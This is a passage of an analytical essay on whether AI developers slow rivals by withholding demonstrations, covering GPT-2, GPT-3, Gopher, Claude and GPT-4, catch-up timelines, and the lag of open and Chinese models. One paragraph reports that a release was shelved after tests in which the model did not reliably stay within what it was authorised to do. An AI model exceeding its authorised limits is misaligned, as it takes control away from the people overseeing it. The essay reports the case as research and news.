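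This explains why Tesla didn't copy Waymo's method, but not why Tesla's own method took so long. Musk had been promising full self-driving for years before Waymo opened to the public, so Tesla evidently wanted it and expected it much sooner. In October 2026 Elluswamy acknowledged that the main obstacles to expansion were still technological, and said they might become mainly regulatory in the first half of 2027, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026).

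The argument about profit fits General Motors better, because the company cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand when it gave up on Cruise's taxis. But the accident in San Francisco had already pushed the expected returns further into the future.

Tesla's approach could still succeed later. Its Texas factory can build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, enough to match Waymo's entire fleet in about two weeks, but Tesla's software can't yet drive everywhere Waymo's does.

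## Holding back a demonstration so as not to speed up rivals

GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and o1 all seem to have sped up rival developers, although Waymo's taxis had little such effect. Some AI developers have worried about speeding up rivals and held back a result for a time. Anthropic says it did so in 2022 with Claude, its language model. OpenAI asked forecasters whether a later or quieter launch of GPT-4 would slow the field down.

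### The argument for keeping quiet

The argument has four premises:

1. A demonstration makes rivals try harder, so they reach the same result sooner.
2. Faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe.
3. The developer can keep the result quiet.
4. The delay gained is worth what the developer and everyone else lose by it.

Nick Bostrom's *Information hazards* supports the first premise. Bostrom also considers a country that is far ahead of its enemies in weapons but may be unable to keep its secrets well enough to stay more than about one generation ahead. If so, inventing weapons faster won't lengthen its lead and will only give both sides more destructive weapons sooner. Bostrom suggests that the leader might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. An AI company that took this advice would slow its research as well as its announcements.

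Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that safety researchers will probably share their work anyway, so more openness would speed up other AI research more than safety research. Faster progress would also give institutions less time to adapt. But he thinks this effect is fairly weak, because a little more openness would change the overall speed only modestly.

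He is more worried about how close the race becomes. Suppose an advanced AI needs six months of safety work after the rest of it is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead may lose first place to someone less careful. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

This argument applies only partly to demonstrations, because Bostrom is mainly discussing code and methods, which followers can use directly. A demonstration is a form of openness about capabilities, which he thinks could intensify the race but also helps governments and the public prepare. Anyone who cites him in favour of keeping results quiet still has to show that the first effect is larger.

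He also thinks the value of secrecy depends on timing. If the dangerous stage of AI is a long way off, a company gains little by hiding a result today, because the result will probably have spread by then anyway.

The fourth premise depends partly on values. Bostrom points out that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mostly about people alive today has a reason to want the benefits of advanced AI soon, even at some risk. Someone who gives future generations equal weight would accept a much longer delay to lower the chance of catastrophe.

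### How much time silence can gain

Keeping quiet can't slow a follower by more than the length of the silence. It also can't slow the follower by more than an immediate demonstration would have saved it:

months gained = the smaller of (months of silence, months an immediate demonstration would have saved)

Suppose a follower would need 12 months to match a result after seeing it, and 18 months without seeing it. An immediate demonstration saves the follower six months. If the leader waits four months, the follower finishes in month 16 instead of month 12, so the leader gains four months. If the leader waits ten months, the follower finishes on its own in month 18, so the leader gains only six months.

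The formula assumes that the follower would take just as long to respond to a later demonstration. In practice the follower would often respond faster, because chips and software improve in the meantime, so the result is an upper limit.

By this reasoning, Anthropic would have gained almost nothing over OpenAI by hiding Claude Mythos Preview, because OpenAI's comparable model was nearly finished. DeepMind's talk on AlphaFold 2 probably saved David Baker's group years of work, so another year of silence might have delayed the group by a full year, but biologists would also have waited longer for a very useful tool. Staying silent delays rivals most when the result would surprise them, whether or not it is dangerous.

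### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It released only a much smaller version, citing "concerns about malicious applications". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) gives examples such as fake news, impersonating people by email and automating abusive posts on social media. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion, about nine months after the announcement.

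When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it demonstrated what the model could do and described the method in a paper, but withheld the trained parameters. The episode is therefore evidence about whether withholding a model keeps others from getting one, and much weaker evidence about the effect of withholding a demonstration.

Withholding the full-sized GPT-2 didn't keep others from getting one for long. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling rebuilt it. They adapted the code for Grover, a similar text generator from other researchers, to train in the same way as GPT-2, and kept most of Grover's settings. Like OpenAI, they collected training text from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had approved of.

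The students' model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. Google provided the computing to train it, worth about $50,000 at cloud prices. The students published the model between OpenAI's August release and the final one, so six to nine months after the announcement.

According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew by August of five other groups that had replicated the complete model, and some of them also chose a staged release.

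Withholding the model also gave people a reason to rebuild it. Gokaslan and colleagues write that they wanted to replicate GPT-2 because OpenAI had not released the largest version and others could build on their replica. They also argued that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so releasing one would help defenders. Bostrom had warned in *Information hazards* that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because they suggest that the idea is valuable. OpenAI had publicised the model and called it potentially dangerous, which must have made replicating it more attractive.

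Opinions differed on OpenAI's decision to withhold its full language model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research could continue sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse their models. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the replications had made the withholding pointless, while Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belonged, called it "a useful experiment".

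In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its plan to give the field a complete example of a staged release. It had found minimal evidence of misuse, which could mean that the caution worked or that the model was never very dangerous.

A staged release can also fail much faster. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that in 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service. Someone leaked the parameters 12 days later.

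### The delayed papers on GPT-3 and Gopher

OpenAI and DeepMind came closer to withholding a demonstration when they delayed their papers on GPT-3 and Gopher. Until each paper came out, rivals had no official confirmation that the model existed.

Ben Cottier estimates that OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper about seven months after it finished training the model, and could have done so four months sooner. He thinks OpenAI waited partly to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. His other estimates imply that the paper still saved Google and DeepMind some time when it appeared. If so, the delay held both companies back by the full four months. The effect on DeepMind was smaller if researchers there already knew about GPT-3, which is possible because Geoffrey Irving had moved there from OpenAI.

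The delay also does not seem to have been part of a consistent policy. In January 2020, about when the GPT-3 paper could have been ready, OpenAI published its scaling laws, which gave rivals one of the best reasons to build a very large language model.

DeepMind waited longer to disclose Gopher, publishing the paper a year after training the model. Cottier thinks this was about nine months later than necessary. Irving told him that DeepMind had withheld the parameters, code and data to limit the spread of "objects that can cause harm if not aligned further". Cottier suspects the paper was late for the same reason, although Irving's explanation did not cover the paper.

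Cottier believes both delays significantly slowed the spread of similar models. This is easier to accept for GPT-3 than for Gopher, because rivals already knew by 2021 that such models worked, and Naver announced one in May of that year without DeepMind's help. An earlier Gopher paper could still have taught rivals a lot about training a model of that size, and may have spared them some mistakes.

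The two delays support the third premise, because both companies kept a finished model out of public view for more than half a year.

EleutherAI never had enough chips to train a full-sized GPT-3, so its failure to do so isn't clear evidence of restraint. Even if some members had doubts about training one, it's unclear whether those doubts would have stopped them. The group said it wanted academic and independent researchers to have access to large models, partly so that they could study the models' safety.

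### What forecasters told OpenAI about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* discusses "acceleration risk", the risk that competition could lower safety standards, spread bad practices and bring powerful AI sooner. To study this risk, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changes to the launch, such as a different date, publicity or way of selling the model, would affect concrete signs of acceleration.

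The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including waiting another six months to launch GPT-4 and launching it more quietly than GPT-3.

Avoiding attention would have been difficult. GPT-3 had attracted a huge amount despite its quiet launch. OpenAI concluded from its recent launches that announcing a new ability quietly makes little difference when people can easily try it for themselves.

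OpenAI did not publish the forecasters' numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether the forecasters expected a six-month wait to slow rivals by six months or by two weeks. OpenAI also called its method experimental.

The forecasts had little visible effect on the launch. OpenAI says acceleration risk was one reason it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before releasing GPT-4. But it doesn't say that it added any time because of the forecasts, or that it reduced the publicity. It offered GPT-4 to the public mainly through ChatGPT, which already had a huge audience.

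From a second study, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was most likely to affect other countries by increasing demand for competing products. Much the same happened in China after ChatGPT. OpenAI also listed factors that can speed up AI development however a company handles a launch, such as government policy and the know-how that scientists pass to one another.

### Anthropic's decision in 2022

Claude is the best test of this argument. *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, says Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude and "decided to prioritize using it for safety research" instead of releasing it. The paper cites this as an example of caution about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It also says Anthropic generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. By the time the paper was published, Anthropic had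 begun offering Claude to customers because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Anthropic wrote this after ChatGPT came out, and there is no independent record of its reasoning. But it held back the whole system, whereas OpenAI held back only GPT-2's parameters, and the reason it gives closely matches the argument for holding back a demonstration.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six to nine months after Anthropic trained Claude. Anthropic would have needed some of that time to prepare a product, so by the time ChatGPT came out, holding Claude back had delayed its release by less than the full six to nine months. After that, Anthropic could no longer conceal what such a chatbot could do by withholding Claude.

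Whether those months slowed rivals depends on how people would have reacted to Claude. If it had caused the same rush as ChatGPT, Baidu and Zhipu might have launched their chatbots in 2022, and Anthropic's decision delayed rival chatbots by a few months. But earlier chatbots had caused no such rush, and Anthropic, then a small company, might well have offered Claude only to a few business customers instead of giving everyone free access, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Anthropic's restraint most likely delayed rivals somewhat, but by less than the full time it held Claude back.

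The harm to Anthropic is clearer, because OpenAI won the early users and attention and decided when the race to build chatbots began. But the damage didn't last. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in March 2024, about two years after Anthropic trained the first Claude.

In its essay on AI safety, Anthropic argues that some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need to work with them. A company that believes this has to stay near the front, and will sometimes be in front. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one reader recalled an Anthropic employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front of the pack but not at the very front. The reader thought this was hard to square with releasing Claude while it was better than anything else the public could use. The reader also feared that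 OpenAI and Anthropic were "nontrivially accelerating AI hype and progress" by racing each other. The employee's remark is second-hand, but the worry looks stronger now than it did in 2023, because Anthropic has repeatedly led the field.

### Acceleration, misuse and trade secrets

Developers also hold things back to prevent misuse or to protect a product, and their motive is often clearer from what they hide than from what they say. A developer worried about speeding up rivals has to hide the capability itself. One worried about misuse can show the capability as long as it restricts the model, and one protecting its business usually wants to publicize what the product can do while keeping how it works secret.

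| Case | What the developer held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | The larger versions, for up to nine months | Misuse |
| GPT-3, 2020 | The paper, for about four months | Partly acceleration, by Cottier's account |
| Gopher, 2020–21 | The paper, for about nine months, and the parameters, code and data | Harm from models that need more safety work (given for the parameters, code and data) |
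| Claude, 2022 | The whole model | Acceleration, and a preference for safety research |
| GPT-4, 2023 | The release, for six months | Safety, including acceleration |
| GPT-4, 2023 | The size and training method | Competition and safety |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | A planned public release | The model's own behaviour |

The argument about acceleration doesn't apply to most recent cases, because the developers still showed what their models could do. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of what people might do with it, but publicly described its capabilities. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought partly for competitive reasons, and showed Sora's videos almost ten months before it released the model.

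The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't fit any of the three motives. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. That would be a good reason to delay a release even if OpenAI had no competitors.

The next month, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. It warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Rivals couldn't use the model, but they could see what it had produced. Whatever its reason for withholding the model, OpenAI was evidently not trying to hide the capability.

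### Objections and replies

People often object that rivals are close behind anyway. This objection is good when several companies are already working on the same thing, as they were before the Olympiad gold medals of 2025, but weaker when the leader has surprised everyone. A leader seldom knows which situation it is in. Some people at OpenAI were apparently worried that another developer would produce something like GPT-3 first, yet nobody announced a comparable model for a year. Cottier argues that developers should check more carefully whether they are in a race to publish.

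As more companies reach the frontier, each can gain less by holding back a demonstration on its own. Even if no rival is close today, one may show the same thing soon, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Suppose each rival has a 30% chance of doing so within six months (an invented figure). The chance that the result stays hidden for that long is 70% with one rival and about 17% (0.7^5) with five acting independently. Even a few months' delay may be worthwhile, especially if the safety work is nearly finished, but a careful company that waits may also leave the first public version to a careless one.

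Secrets also leak. A journalist seems to have mentioned DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, or early work on it, 11 months before the company announced it. Bostrom suggests that information may leak faster when the gap between leader and follower is larger, which would make the biggest breakthroughs the hardest to hide. But a rumour is less persuasive than a working product, and is unlikely to convince an executive to commit millions of dollars. Silence therefore probably works better against distant followers than against the leading laboratories, whose staff know one another and change jobs. This weakens the case for holding back a demonstration, because the leading laboratories can usually catch up soonest.

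A more serious objection is that governments and the public can't prepare for something they don't know exists. Bostrom counts such preparation as a benefit of openness about capabilities, and Anthropic partly agrees in its essay. Anthropic says that if AI turns out to be extremely hard to make safe, the company's job will be to provide evidence of this and raise the alarm. It could hardly do that without showing people what its models can do.

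A developer that holds back a demonstration can still inform governments and independent testers privately. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tested Mythos Preview, which most people couldn't use. Bostrom notes that developers may want to choose their audience, and that others will think the issue too important to leave to programmers, executives and officials. Private briefings also work only if officials act on them. Stalin's government received a report on the atomic bomb in 1941 and did almost nothing about it until the bomb had been publicly shown to work.

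Withholding a model slows rivals, but its owner can still use it. Anthropic's 2023 essay mentions programming models that made AI researchers more productive. A company with a much better private model might therefore pull further ahead, and the frontier could move faster while publicly available models stayed the same. Bostrom's argument is a partial defence of withholding, since a bigger lead gives the leader more room to stop and do safety work. That helps only if the leader does stop, and outsiders can't easily check how it is using a model they don't know about.

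Finally, holding back a demonstration could lead to a larger rush later than the one the company was trying to prevent. If the company keeps improving its models in private and then releases the latest one, rivals and the public see several steps of progress at once. Rivals would also have better chips by then. A company could avoid this by slowing its research too, or by releasing weaker versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The objection is plausible but untested, since there is no clear historical case of such a jump.

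### The calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*: placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too, the news agency ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

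This differs from the approach Anthropic described in 2023. Coordination would address the problem that someone else will show the result, which one company can't solve by staying silent. Evaluators inside the companies would know about models the public had not seen, so a developer could delay a release without keeping the model secret from everyone outside the company.

None of the three steps requires a company to keep its results secret, and OpenAI published its 722 mathematical manuscripts less than four weeks after Amodei's essay.

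## How the delays compare, and whether they are getting shorter

Rivals have taken from two days to about six years to match a result. How much a developer gains by keeping a result quiet depends on how fast rivals would otherwise have matched it. The table lists the AI cases by date. The "first similar system" is the first rival system of the same kind, even if it was worse than the original.

| What the leader showed | Recipe public? | Could rivals use it? | Main remaining work | First similar system | Match | Time saved |
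|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Yes | Smaller versions | Training text, some compute | 6 months at most | 6 months at most | – |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Yes | Yes | Chips, engineers | 7 months | 7 months | 6 months (1–18) for Google and DeepMind |
| Waymo's public taxis, October 2020 | No | As passengers | Rare situations, proof of safety | 16 months | 55 months at most (Baidu's fleet), 6 years (Tesla's) | Little |
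| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | Outline | No | Connecting the parts | 5.5 months | Not before DeepMind published the method | Probably years |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Mostly | Yes | Real users' prompts, better base models | 3.5 months | About a year, in Chinese | – |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | No | Yes | Chips, time to train and test | 9 months | 12 months | – |
| Gemini 1.5's million-token input, February 2024 | Similar methods were | A few customers | Memory, cost | 1 month | 9 months | – |
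| Sora, February 2024 | Outline | No | Filtering and captioning video | 1 month | 7.5 months, by Meta's own test | Months |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Yes, without code | Not freely | Writing the code, training | 4 months | 4 months, on one test | – |
| o1, September 2024 | General method only | Yes, with its reasoning hidden | Rewards, checking answers | 69 days | 130 days, in mathematics and programming | – |
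| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | No | No | None for DeepMind | 2 days | 2 days | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No | A few organisations | Very little for OpenAI | 23 days at most | 23 days at most | Almost none |

The GPT-3 figure in the last column is the only published estimate, and it comes from Ben Cottier. The other entries are rough judgements based on how far rivals had already got, and a dash means there is too little evidence to make one.

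The two shortest delays are also the most recent, but in both cases the rivals were already developing their own versions, so these delays are weak evidence of how fast anyone can react to a breakthrough.

### Four explanations

Rivals took longer to match GPT-3 than o1, which suggests that a published method isn't what makes them fast. They also took up to half a year to match GPT-2, even though OpenAI had described it in a paper. The two quickest matches followed demonstrations with no published method. A published method does seem to have helped ChatGPT's first Chinese rivals, and it probably helped with AlphaFold 3 too, since nobody matched AlphaFold 2 from the talk alone. Companies have also published less as more of them have joined the field, so secrecy and quick followers now tend to occur together whether or not published methods matter.

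Compute cost could explain why rivals followed o1 quickly, since it was cheap to reproduce for a company with a strong base model, and why they took a year to match GPT-4, which was expensive. But GPT-2 still took months to rebuild even though it was cheap, and compute was never the main obstacle for Waymo's rivals.

Companies with much less compute have also stayed fairly close to the leaders, so a leader's spending is a poor guide to what a follower will need. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, less than six months after GPT-5's release. By Epoch AI's figures, training Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of the compute used to train GPT-5, although the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

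The explanation that best fits these cases is that quick followers already had most of the parts. It fits the Olympiad, Mythos Preview, o1 and much of the response to Sora. Google's slow answer to GPT-3 and Anthropic's long wait before selling million-token inputs are evidence against it, as is the slowness of Waymo's rivals, who also had many of the parts. The explanation is also hard to disprove, since anyone can say afterward that a slow follower must have lacked some important part. A fair test would use dated records to list what each rival had before the demonstration, and predict the delay from that.

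Commercial demand seems to affect when rivals start more than how long the work takes them. Strong demand explains the rush of chatbots after ChatGPT, and weak demand helps explain why American companies were slow to sell million-token inputs. But rivals took a year or more to match GPT-4 and driverless taxis, which had obvious customers, and they reproduced the Olympiad results even though hardly anyone pays for such proofs.

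Twelve hand-picked cases can't settle which of the four explanations is right, because each explanation may or may not apply, which makes 16 possible combinations. Several explanations can also fit the same case. For example, o1 was cheap to reproduce, in demand and close to what DeepSeek already had, so its short delay supports all three explanations equally. The sample also includes only famous cases, so it leaves out any demonstration that nobody tried to match.

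### Open models have stayed a few months behind

Epoch AI compared many open and closed models from January 2023 to October 2025, which avoids picking cases by hand. Using its Capabilities Index, it measured how long after closed models the open ones reached each score, and treated two models as level if the difference between them was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for example, scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, so it counts as a match after about 14 months. The average delay was 3.5 months (90% range 1.1 to 5.3), though Epoch AI's headline gives it as three months. At times there was no gap, as when the open Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

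Epoch AI used a slightly different method for 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The delay between that date and the day in question averaged four months. To test for significance, Epoch AI recalculated all the scores many times from randomly resampled test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

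That rule favors the open models. If an open model must score higher, the average delay rises to six months. The score gap also suggests that four months is too low. It averaged 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart.

The change from three months to four doesn't show that the gap is growing, because four is well inside the earlier range and the methods differ. There is also no sign that the gap is shrinking. The clearest drop in the delay came earlier. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, the benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. DeepSeek-R1, the first strong open reasoning model, came only four months after o1-preview.

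Other measures give similar figures. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which also combines many tests. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones across dozens of tests, even though the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power.

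Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* claims a much shorter delay, saying that competitors can now match the best systems in weeks. Its example is Zhipu's GLM-5, which came out within a week of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But GLM-5 scored 146.6 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 155.3 for Opus 4.6, and was slightly below o3, which OpenAI had released ten months earlier.

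### Where the figure of nine months comes from

In November 2026 news outlets reported that Chinese developers might fall up to nine months behind. American companies had been blocking distillation more aggressively since September. On 19 November a US Commerce Department rule also began restricting overseas data centres that rent advanced computing to Chinese companies. The rule requires a licence above a threshold of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

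Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* put the nine months in its headline and attributed them to both measures. The number comes from The Information and concerns only distillation. According to the South Korean broadcaster SBS, which summarised The Information's report, one source described an estimate made inside DeepSeek that the gap to the best American models could grow to nine months, from three to six, if distillation became completely impossible.

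The other reports that Tom's Hardware drew on measured different things. It cites a Bloomberg report of surplus computing capacity in Asia since the rule, which suggests that the rule is working but does not measure the gap. It also describes Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5 in general, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives that figure only for cyber tests.

Unnamed people familiar with the companies told Reuters that Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because of safeguards against distillation, and that the chip rule could push the model into 2027. They also said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing (Reuters, in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

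A longer wait between releases increases the average lag even if the developer gets no worse at catching up. Suppose each new model is four months behind on the day it comes out. If the developer releases a model every six months, its latest one is on average three months old, so the average lag is seven months. If it releases one every 12 months, the average lag is ten months. The lag of the best open model overall would be less affected, because another company may release a model in the meantime.

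### What the restrictions could reveal

A lag in months doesn't show how the follower caught up. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, researchers and data, and those that come from the United States. The American sources include smuggled chips, distillation, training tasks bought from American suppliers, espionage and the use of American models in research. All of these can shorten the measured gap by giving the follower more than a demonstration that something works.

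How much each contributes is in dispute. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy and says that DeepSeek used it to train R1, which the company denies. American officials also say DeepSeek trained its V4 model on smuggled Nvidia chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

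The crackdown is a rough experiment on this question because it cuts off distillation but still lets Chinese developers see what each new American model does. If the gap hardly changes, distillation was contributing little, and demonstrations, published research and the developers' own work must explain most of their speed. If the gap grows from about four and a half months to nine, distillation was saving them about four and a half months. Neither result would separate the effect of demonstrations from that of published research.

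The experiment is poorly controlled. Developers are looking for ways round the safeguards, and The Business Times reports that Moonshot has turned to distilling models from Google and Meta. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* says that attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. But OpenAI ran this test itself, and rivals can still train on the models' ordinary answers. The gap could also grow simply because American developers speed up.

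The chip rule makes the result harder to interpret, but its effects should come later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that limits on distillation affect the later stages of training, which produce the smaller updates between flagship models, while limits on compute affect the large runs that produce new base models. Data centres already renting to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so a slowdown in minor updates before then would suggest that the limits on distillation were responsible.

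Comparing developers could also help. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more heavily on overseas Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on Chinese chips. If all four slow down equally, the chip rule is probably not the main cause.

### A model in which a wider gap helps the follower

*Agreements Have a Clock* puts all these channels into one equation:

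follower's speed = its own research + δ × gap

Here δ is the share of the gap that knowledge from the leader closes each month. This knowledge helps less as the follower gets closer, so a leader that stops advancing stays ahead for longer than its lead in months would suggest.

Let u be the follower's gain from the leader divided by its gain from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, and its own research continues at a constant speed,

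time to catch up ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Suppose the lead is six months and catching up would take 12. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured them. The ratio is 2, which requires u to be about 3.92, so the follower gets 3.92 ÷ 4.92 = 80% of its progress from the leader. That share includes every channel, from demonstrations to distillation. If catching up still took 12 months, the share would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead.

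The equation also suggests how the distillation measures might affect the lag. In this example δ is ln(4.92) ÷ 12, or about 0.133. A follower that keeps pace with a steady leader settles at a lag of 0.80 ÷ 0.133 = 6 months. If the measures cut δ by a third, the lag would eventually rise to nine months, but after six months it would have reached only about seven. Anyone who measures the lag in the spring of 2027 could therefore conclude too early that the restrictions had little effect.

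### How the choice of measure can make a gap narrow

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask whether developers on a fixed budget will catch up with those that keep spending more. They assume that better chips and algorithms reach everyone, so even a fixed budget buys exponentially more effective compute over time, though the leader's compute grows faster. They prove that if a score has an upper limit and never falls as compute grows, the gap in that score eventually shrinks to nothing, because both developers approach the same limit.

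The gap between the same models can widen when measured on another scale. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. In a hypothetical example, two developers both start with an error rate of 20%, and effective compute grows tenfold a year for the leader and threefold for the follower.

| Years later | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in points | Leader's tasks per error | Follower's tasks per error |
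|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96.6% | 91.4% | 5.2 | 29 | 12 |
| 10 | 99.4% | 96.3% | 3.1 | 174 | 27 |
| 20 | 99.98% | 99.3% | 0.7 | 6,000 | 148 |

The gap in scores narrows after year five, but the follower goes from making about two and a half times as many errors as the leader to making about 40 times as many. That difference might not matter to someone who checks every answer, but it would matter a great deal to someone who wants to leave the model working alone for weeks.

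Measuring the lag in time largely avoids this problem, because the lag depends only on when each model reached a given level, whichever scale is used. In the example, the follower is 2.6 years behind after five years and 5.2 years behind after ten, on both scales. But the lag is hard to measure once scores get close to the ceiling. After 20 years the follower would be more than ten years behind, yet on a test of 200 questions it would make only one or two mistakes and the leader probably none. If statistically insignificant differences were ignored, the follower would seem to have caught up.
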